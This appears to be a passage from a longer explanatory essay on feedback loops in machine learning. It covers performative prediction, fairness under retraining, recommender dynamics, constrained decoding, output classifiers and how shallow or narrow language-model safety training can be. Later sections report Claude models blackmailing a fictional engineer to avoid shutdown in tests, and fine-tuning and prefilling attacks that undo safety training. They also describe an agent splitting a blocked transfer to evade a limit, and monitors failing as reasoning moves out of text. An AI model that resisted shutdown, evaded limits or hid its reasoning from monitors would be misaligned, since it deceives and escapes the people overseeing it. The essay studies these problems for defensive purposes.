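Suppose 10% of a bank's borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and for each percentage point of predicted risk, the bank charges enough extra interest to raise the default rate by half a point. If the bank starts by predicting 10%, it observes 15%. It retrains, predicts 15% and observes 17.5%. With further retraining, the predictions rise toward 20%, where the predicted and observed rates match and retraining no longer changes the prediction.

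The process settles because the default rate moves by less than the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The minimum curvature of the loss, $\gamma$, measures how precisely the data determine the best model, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is one half in the bank example.

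If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one counterexample from *Performative Prediction* (2020), the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. A road would behave like this if it jammed whenever an app predicted light traffic and cleared whenever the app predicted a jam. Each retrained model would then be wrong in the opposite direction from the last. Neural networks generally lack the required curvature, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining them will settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, still presents the same condition for this kind of retraining.

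Even when retraining converges, the result may be poor. In the bank example, the stable prediction of 20% is exactly right on average, with a mean squared error of 0.16. If the bank predicted no risk at all, it would charge the lowest rate, and only 10% of borrowers would default. That prediction would be too low, but its mean squared error would be smaller, at 0.10. Retraining can't find this solution because each round fits the model to the latest data without accounting for how the new model would change them.

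The stable model is close to the best one if the data change only slightly in response to the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ is how quickly the loss can change with the data. When the data change more, retraining can lead to the worst possible model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the only stable model, and that model has the highest loss.

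Keeping old data can help retraining converge. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. They also observed faster convergence in tests. But the stable model that their method converges to may not be a good one.

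### Stable and unfair

A model can also be stable because the people it served badly have left. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a service that makes one prediction for all its users. The right answer is 1 for group A, which makes up 70% of users, and 0 for group B. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.7, which gives A an error of 0.09 and B an error of 0.49. Because B has the larger error, its users gradually leave, and A's share rises to 74%, then 79%, and eventually 100%, at which point the model is perfectly accurate for the remaining users.

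In another of the paper's examples, nobody leaves, but people inflate their scores to get accepted, and group A can inflate its scores far more than group B can. Retraining raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.625 to compensate. The model's decisions about A are then always correct, but in B it wrongly rejects qualified people whose scores are just above 0.5 and who can barely raise them, so its accuracy for B is only 88%.

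Adding a standard fairness method to each round of retraining can stop the process from converging. Penalising the variance between the groups' losses can remove the curvature that the convergence proof needs. In one example of training on the worst plausible mix of groups, each update attracts the group it favours, which leaves the other group worse off, and the model alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever.

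Jin and colleagues propose a penalty that preserves the curvature. If $p_s$ is group $s$'s share of the population and $\mathcal{L}_s$ is its loss, each round of retraining minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \rho\sum_s p_s\,\mathcal{L}_s(\theta)^2$$

Squaring the losses makes large ones count more, so the worse-off group gets more weight. It also makes the convergence condition stricter. If $\beta = \gamma$ and no loss exceeds 1, the proof covers $\varepsilon$ up to one half without the penalty but only up to one quarter at $\rho = 1$. With a stronger fairness penalty, convergence is therefore guaranteed only for populations that react less.

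Experiments tested the penalty and two variants on synthetic data, credit records and images of handwritten digits, with invented rules for how people respond. Larger values of $\rho$ led to smaller gaps between the groups. The digit experiment used a neural network, which the proof doesn't cover, and some of its runs were unstable.

In the paper's first example, the penalty slows group B's disappearance but does not prevent it. At $\rho = 1$ the prediction falls from 0.7 to about 0.63, so A's share rises to 72.5% after one round instead of 74%. But the prediction stays closer to A's answer as long as A is the majority, so B keeps losing share. The convergence condition fails in this example, which is the kind of case where a fairness rule would matter most.

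### Fair in training, unfair in use

A model can become unfair even before anyone retrains it. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) show in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* that this can happen with no change in the people concerned. Many fairness criteria compare predictions with outcomes, and a new model changes outcomes by changing decisions.

In one example, a lender uses a model to predict whether an applicant will become a homeowner. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants become homeowners. A loan multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the share to 81%. Before the lender uses the model, 30% of low-income applicants in both groups get loans, so 45% of low-income applicants become homeowners. The model predicts that low-income applicants won't become homeowners, and it is right 55% of the time in each group. A common fairness requirement is that such predictions be equally accurate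 across groups.

Suppose loan officers respond to the predictions by helping the disadvantaged group, raising its approval rate among low-income applicants from 30% to 90%. Now 76% of these applicants become homeowners, so the prediction that they won't is right only 24% of the time, compared with 55% in the other group. The model fails the fairness check because the extra loans helped more people in the disadvantaged group become homeowners.

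Retraining could then undo the benefit. The disadvantaged group has twice as many low-income members as the other, so about 66% of all low-income applicants in the new records become homeowners. A model retrained on these records would predict success for low-income applicants, and officers might conclude that these applicants no longer need extra help.

Demographic parity avoids this problem because it depends only on the predictions. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend predicting what would happen under a fixed course of action instead, such as giving no loan. That figure stays at 30% however many loans the officers approve, and fairness criteria based on it still hold after deployment. But the lender never sees what would have happened to a borrower without the loan. It has to estimate this from similar people who didn't get one, and the estimate will be wrong if officers chose borrowers for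 reasons missing from the records.

### Recommendations that change the network

Recommender systems have especially tight feedback loops, because people can mostly respond only to what the system shows them. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) simulated the "people you may know" feature of a social network with 1,000 members, 65% of them in a majority group. The scoring formula stayed fixed, but it used the current network, so each new connection affected later suggestions.

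With no fairness rule, the majority's lead in average number of connections grew from 30% to 60% over 2,500 steps. Akpinar and colleagues then re-ranked each list of suggestions so that both groups appeared in proportion to their size. This reduced the majority's share of exposure from 75.5% to 66.3%, almost exactly the target. The gap in connections still widened, but more slowly, and minority members ended up with only about two more connections each than without the rule.

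The rule controlled who appeared in the suggestions, but majority members also requested suggestions more often and were more likely to connect with the people they saw. A second rule took the chance of connecting into account. Among the people suggested, the majority's share of new connections was then 65.4%, very close to its share of members. But its share was 68.7% when both people in each connection were counted, so the gap kept growing. A platform that monitored only the suggestions would have reported success under both rules.

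In a simpler mathematical model, Akpinar and colleagues prove that a rule can keep average network sizes equal if the rule's strength changes with the network's current state. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) develops a similar idea, in which a fast controller ranks individual items and a slower process chooses the fairness target. It concludes that no intervention helps in every system, because the right choice depends on the structure of the feedback.

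### A recommender trained under a moving constraint

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation*, put the fairness requirement into training. They wanted less popular films to get more exposure, and a film's popularity depends partly on how often the system recommends it. They used constrained policy optimization, limiting the share of recommendations that went to the most popular fifth of films, and updated that group as exposure changed. They compared this method with a standard recommender whose results were re-ranked for fairness.

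These are results for lists of 20 films on a dataset of 100,000 ratings. The accuracy score would be 100 for a perfect ranking.

| Method | Accuracy score | Popular films in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recommender | 5.7 | 100% |
| Standard recommender, re-ranked | 4.4 | 91% |
| Trained with a limit of 100% | 9.3 | 86% |
| Trained with a limit of 80% | 7.1 | 66% |
| Trained with a limit of 40% | 2.9 | 37% |

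A limit of 100% rules nothing out, so the trained policy's higher accuracy in that row comes from a better recommender, not from the way it handles fairness. A proper comparison would have re-ranked the output of that same recommender. On a dataset of a million ratings, the policy with the 40% limit also missed its target, and 61% of its recommendations were popular films.

Ge and colleagues also ran both approaches for 400 steps. The re-ranker updated its list of popular films only after every 100 recommendations, while the trained policy kept learning throughout. By the end, the trained policy spread exposure more evenly, though its results fluctuated more. The re-ranker could choose only from the standard recommender's top 200 candidates, most of them already popular, which probably explains part of the difference.

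In simulations of music recommenders, this kind of feedback has both worsened and reduced imbalances. Lesota, Geiger and Walder (2024), in *Oh, Behave!*, simulated repeated recommendation and found that most of the models they tested recommended a smaller proportion of local artists over time. Listeners in less represented countries, such as Finland, were the most affected in the long term. But Akpinar and colleagues describe a simulation by Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) in which re-ranking songs to correct a gender imbalance gradually made the underlying recommender fairer.

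### Models trained on model outputs

A new model's training data may also include an old model's outputs. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a program that labels photos. Some people post its labels online, and the developer later collects them to train the next version.

Suppose a set of photos of female healthcare workers contains no clue as to whether each person is a doctor or a nurse, and two thirds are nurses. A program that always gives the most likely label labels them all nurses. If half of the new labels each round come from the program and half from people, the share labelled "nurse" in the training data rises from 67% towards 83%. With no human labels, it would approach 100%. A program that picks labels at random in the proportions it has learned keeps the share at about two thirds, but only 56% of its labels are correct, compared with 67% for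 the program that always chooses "nurse".

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far bias can grow. Suppose each round adds $m$ examples with human labels and $k$ with model labels, and training never moves the bias of a model's outputs more than $\delta$ away from the bias of its training data. Then the total change in bias, after any number of rounds, is at most

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

With 2,000 human labels and 8,000 model labels per round, an error of 1 percentage point can grow to at most 5 points. The bound assumes that the kinds of photos people take don't change and that the human labels keep coming from the original distribution. The second assumption may be hard to meet if people start copying the program's labels.

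In one set of experiments, bias stayed stable for an image classifier but grew considerably for a system that identifies who is doing what in a picture. Text generators became more toxic and repetitive. Methods that draw words at random were much more stable than beam search, which looks for the likeliest text. Deliberately overfitting the model to its training data made beam search more stable because its outputs then resembled that data more closely.

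### When a correction carries over

The re-ranked music recommender improved, whereas the patrol quota would leave the police software as biased as before. Both systems have constraints on their outputs, and the results go into the training data. They probably differ in how the extra exposure affects the records. When people play a song that re-ranking has moved up, the play counts in the artist's favour, and the next model is more likely to recommend that artist without re-ranking. Extra patrols in area A also add records from A, but under a 30% quota, records from A make up only 28% of the new data, so the retrained model continues to favour B.

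Retraining can therefore make a correction last if the corrected decisions produce enough evidence to change the model's own choices. It preserves the distortion if the records don't separate what the system found from how often it looked, as with patrols, or how people fared from the help they received, as with the loans. Collecting more of the same records doesn't solve this. The solution is to weight the data to account for the system's past choices, or to keep adding evidence that the system did not influence, such as residents' reports or human labels.

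Before lifting a constraint, an operator can check whether the model is learning from the corrections by retraining a copy on the latest records and comparing its uncorrected decisions with those of the previous version. If the model is learning, the copy will need fewer corrections. Otherwise, the improvement still comes entirely from the constraint, even if the results look good while it is in place.

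## Do language models show the same pattern?

Language models mostly show the same pattern. Rules on a model's outputs work only while they are in force, and they can distort what the model writes. Safety training can look thorough while changing very little. But language models can also learn from explanations, which sometimes improves their behaviour in situations far from the training data.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities that the model gives to the possible next tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

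$$P(w_1 \ldots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

An early token can commit the text to a direction, as the choice at the fork does in the two-decision task. An agent built on a language model also makes a second, slower series of decisions. Each decision is a finished output, such as a command or a message, and its result becomes part of the text the model reads next.

Engineers constrain a language model's outputs in several ways. A token mask sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, blocking them as a shield blocks actions. Reward-guided decoding, such as Zhou and colleagues' method, raises the probability of tokens that should lead to better results. An output classifier is a separate model that stops text that looks harmful.

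### Masks that distort the text

Developers often use masks to make a model produce valid code or data. A grammar defines which texts are valid, and at each step the mask removes any token that would make a valid text impossible. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this makes the answers worse. A model asked for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1 gets it right about 90% of the time. When a mask enforced a grammar that allows only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, that rate fell to 30%.

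Much of the distortion comes from the first digit. The grammar allows both 0 and 1 there, and the model gives them about equal probability, so roughly half of the strings start with 0. The mask then forces four more 0s. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses the same grammar with a model that gives all 17 valid strings equal probability. That model should write 00000 one time in 17, but under the mask it does so half the time.

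Park and colleagues aim for exact conditioning instead of masking, so they weight each token by the chance that the model would go on to finish a valid text. Nobody can compute that chance exactly for a large model, so their algorithm estimates it from the texts it generates. It starts as an ordinary mask, with every permitted token weighted at 1. After each text, it calculates how much probability the mask removed at each step and lowers the weights accordingly. In their example, the model almost never ends a string after a 0. A single attempt that produces 00000 therefore cuts the weight of starting with 0 from 1 to about four in ten billion, and nearly all later strings start with 1.

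The algorithm provably converges to the right distribution, but it can be slow. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 tasks. On one programming task, the repaired version wrote a correct program 1,588 times, compared with 12 for the plain mask. On another, where the weights converged slowly, the repaired version succeeded 69 times and the plain mask 363 times, because the mask's bias happened to favour the most likely answer. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the algorithm is slow because it must encounter each kind of error before it can correct for it, and long texts can go wrong in a vast number of ways.

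*TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) compares Park and colleagues' algorithm with two other repairs that reach the same distribution. One keeps many partial texts and repeatedly resamples them, which is fast on graphics processors but needs more memory. The other starts from a complete text and repeatedly rewrites its ending, and it can converge quickly on structured tasks.

Training the model for the constraint avoids the extra work at run time. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt a model to a grammar. A frozen copy of a model provides the reward by scoring how likely the output is given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from the output. Averaged over three tasks and three model sizes, this training improved results by 9.8 points over a mask that always picks the most likely permitted token, with the same amount of computation at run time. Brorholt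 and colleagues found the same advantage for policies that trained with their shield.

Park and colleagues note that their analysis of this distortion covers any rule that software can check from left to right, not just grammar. Suppose a bank's chatbot has a mask that prevents it from writing customers' names. The mask blocks a name only when the model is about to write it. If the model has already written "this account belongs to", it must finish the sentence some other way, and what it writes may be false.

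### What output classifiers cost

A classifier that reads whole passages avoids this problem because it can replace a bad answer with a refusal, but it also wrongly refuses some requests and requires extra computation. The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic, which uses such classifiers to stop people from extracting dangerous information from its Claude models.

According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests and required a lot of computation. An updated version refused about one extra query in 260 (0.38%). Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that this version increased computation by 23.7%. In a bug bounty programme, one person still found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on many different questions.

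The successor improves on both refusals and computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, or 500 refusals per million messages, with a fortieth of the computation of a baseline classifier that processes the whole exchange. More than 1,700 hours of testing produced no attack that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Part of the saving in computation comes from small classifiers that use the model's internal computations instead of processing the text again. The refusal figures for the two generations aren't quite comparable, because the first is an increase on harmless queries and the second is a rate on all traffic. Even so, wrongful refusals now look like a minor drawback of this kind of classifier.

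An average can hide who gets those refusals, though. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that methods that made the language models of the time less likely to produce abusive text also made them worse at handling African-American English and text that mentioned minority groups. They traced this to misleading patterns in the toxicity data. If a group's name appears mostly in abusive examples, for instance, a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of abuse.

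This history is weak evidence of current classifiers' error rates, but the cause of the errors would affect both constraints on outputs and changes to the objective. A developer who used the same faulty toxicity score as a training penalty would build the error into the model. Similarly, the lender in Liu and colleagues' study could do the same harm with a penalty as with a constraint. The remedy is to measure refusals separately for different dialects and groups.

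### A direct comparison in text games

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a correction at run time with one made in training. It used MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games in which agents earn points by pursuing goals, often through lying, theft or violence. People have labelled the harmful choices, so researchers can count them. The main agents used language models to encode the text but weren't chatbots. Each was trained with reinforcement learning to score points in a particular game.

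The training-time method lowers the estimated value of any action that a classifier flags as harmful while the agent learns. It works more like a soft shield present in training than like a new reward. The run-time method leaves the agent unchanged and mixes its action probabilities with those of a classifier that favours harmless actions:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

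At $\alpha = 0$ the agent acts as trained, and at $\alpha = 1$ only the classifier counts. These are the averages over ten test games, with violations and power-seeking scaled so that random choices score 100:

| Agent | Points, % of maximum | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Harm penalty in training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Run-time correction, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
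| Run-time correction, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their run-time method produces more ethical behaviour than the training-time one. The difference is small, however, and the run-time method loses almost half of the original agent's points. The training penalty reduced violations about nine tenths as much as the run-time method did at α = 0.5, and it lost a seventh as many points.

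Much of that loss probably comes from the mixing formula. Suppose an agent has four harmless options and would choose the best one 90% of the time. Because all four are harmless, the classifier gives each a probability of 25%. At α = 0.5, the agent's chance of choosing the best option falls to about 58%. A shield would not have changed that decision. The result is therefore weak evidence against run-time correction in general, but better evidence against applying it when nothing needs correcting.

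The run-time method has an advantage when one kind of harm matters most. Each agent was corrected to reduce one kind, and at α = 0.5 the score for intended harm was 75, compared with 114 for the agent with the training penalty. The scores for deception were 79 and 98, but those for killing were nearly equal. The classifiers were trained on other games, so changing the target didn't require retraining the agent.

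However, narrow targets have side effects. When killing decreased, deception and spying tended to increase, probably because the alternative to killing in these games is often a lesser wrong. An operator who counted only killings would miss that increase.

Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the correction, using the classifier to favour harmful actions in the agents trained with the penalty. Deception, killing and intended harm rose close to the levels of the agents trained only for points, while theft, trespassing and unfairness rose less. Good behaviour from training therefore lasts only if nobody changes the output layer for the worse, which the developer can't prevent when anyone can download the model.

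### Safety training that covers the first few words

Changing the objective can also leave most of a model's behaviour as it was. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the original versions. They found that the token probabilities differed mainly in the first few tokens of an answer.

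Those tokens strongly affect whether the model refuses. Without safety training, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 69% of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually follows such an opening. Safety training could therefore succeed by making the opening more likely, and the safety-trained Llama-2 began 96% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

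When the first few tokens of an answer came from a harmful one, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Qi and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the training. People who write examples of good answers rarely write one that begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so it is never penalized for what follows one. The shielded Snake agent had the same gap in its experience.

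The usual penalty on divergence from the old model may add to the problem. Suppose a model would open with a refusal 10% of the time. Making it do so every time produces a total divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. If every refusal is already safe, changing the later tokens would increase the divergence without earning extra reward.

Safety training this shallow does badly on the retraining test. Further training on a small set of harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88% in six steps, with the largest changes in the first tokens of its answers. Qi and colleagues also cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety, so an operator could accidentally cause some of this damage during a routine update.

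Both of their repairs change the training. One adds examples in which an answer begins badly and then recovers, which made the models more robust to several kinds of attack. The other limits how far later fine-tuning can shift the first tokens, but it helps only if whoever does the fine-tuning agrees to use it. More recently, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced safety examples in stages. Averaged over three models, this suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training on human preferences. Shallowness therefore seems to be a reducible fault of particular training methods rather than a limit of training itself.

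### Teaching reasons

Safety training can also cover too narrow a range of situations. In tests by Anthropic, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, but in the tests the models acted as agents with tools such as email.

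Researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it chose the harmful option in fictional dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Amount, in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
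| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Surprisingly, the examples in the second row hardly helped, although every one showed the model turning down a temptation very like those in the test. Adding reasons helped much more. With a twenty-eighth of the text, the advice data worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, even though in the advice examples a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice.

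In a broader automated audit, training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like dilemmas, and it then almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on test-like cases can therefore make a problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it.

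The content of the advice also mattered. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should act and why. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, this training lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

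These improvements lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, but that stage used tasks about avoiding harm, which would be expected to support good behaviour. A harder retraining test would use tasks unrelated to safety. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* comes closer to that test, and its results are less encouraging. It reports that training a model on documents about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse in similar settings, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. In realistic chat and agent tests, whether the documents described good or bad behaviour made little difference.

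Other results are more positive. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on larger models. These problems all had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress, which a developer can't do for a failure nobody has noticed yet.

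Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, which show that some training carries over much better than the rest. Still, developers should assume a trained behaviour is narrow until tests in quite different situations show otherwise.

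### When an agent's outputs become its inputs

A deployed agent can drift into harm without any retraining, because its outputs change what it reads next. Suppose a company uses an agent to collect overdue bills, and a classifier checks each reminder before it goes out. The agent reads the customer's response before writing the next reminder. If firmer reminders bring in more money, each one is likely to be a little firmer than the last. Thirty increasingly harsh reminders in a month may each pass the check, but together they amount to harassment.

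An agent can also use the constraint itself as feedback. If a payment tool rejects a transfer of $4,500 and the error message gives a limit of $1,000, the agent can make five transfers of $900. Each transfer obeys the rule, but the full $4,500 still leaves the account. With repeated attempts, a harmful action is also more likely to get past an imperfect classifier, just as small risks added up for the drone that kept taking a shortcut. Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers missed about 10% of harmful actions on average.

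Rules that cover the whole sequence can prevent some of this harm. The company could limit the number of reminders per customer and the total transferred per day, much as a fairness shield keeps running counts of its decisions. But someone has to work out beforehand which quantities to count. Training that rewards each answer separately doesn't solve this problem either, because it doesn't penalize harm that builds up over many answers.

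A monitor could instead look for signs that the agent is planning to get around a rule. If the model writes out its reasoning, the monitor can read that along with the actions. Lindsey warns that this may become less effective as models do more of their thinking outside the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that read a model's internal activations.
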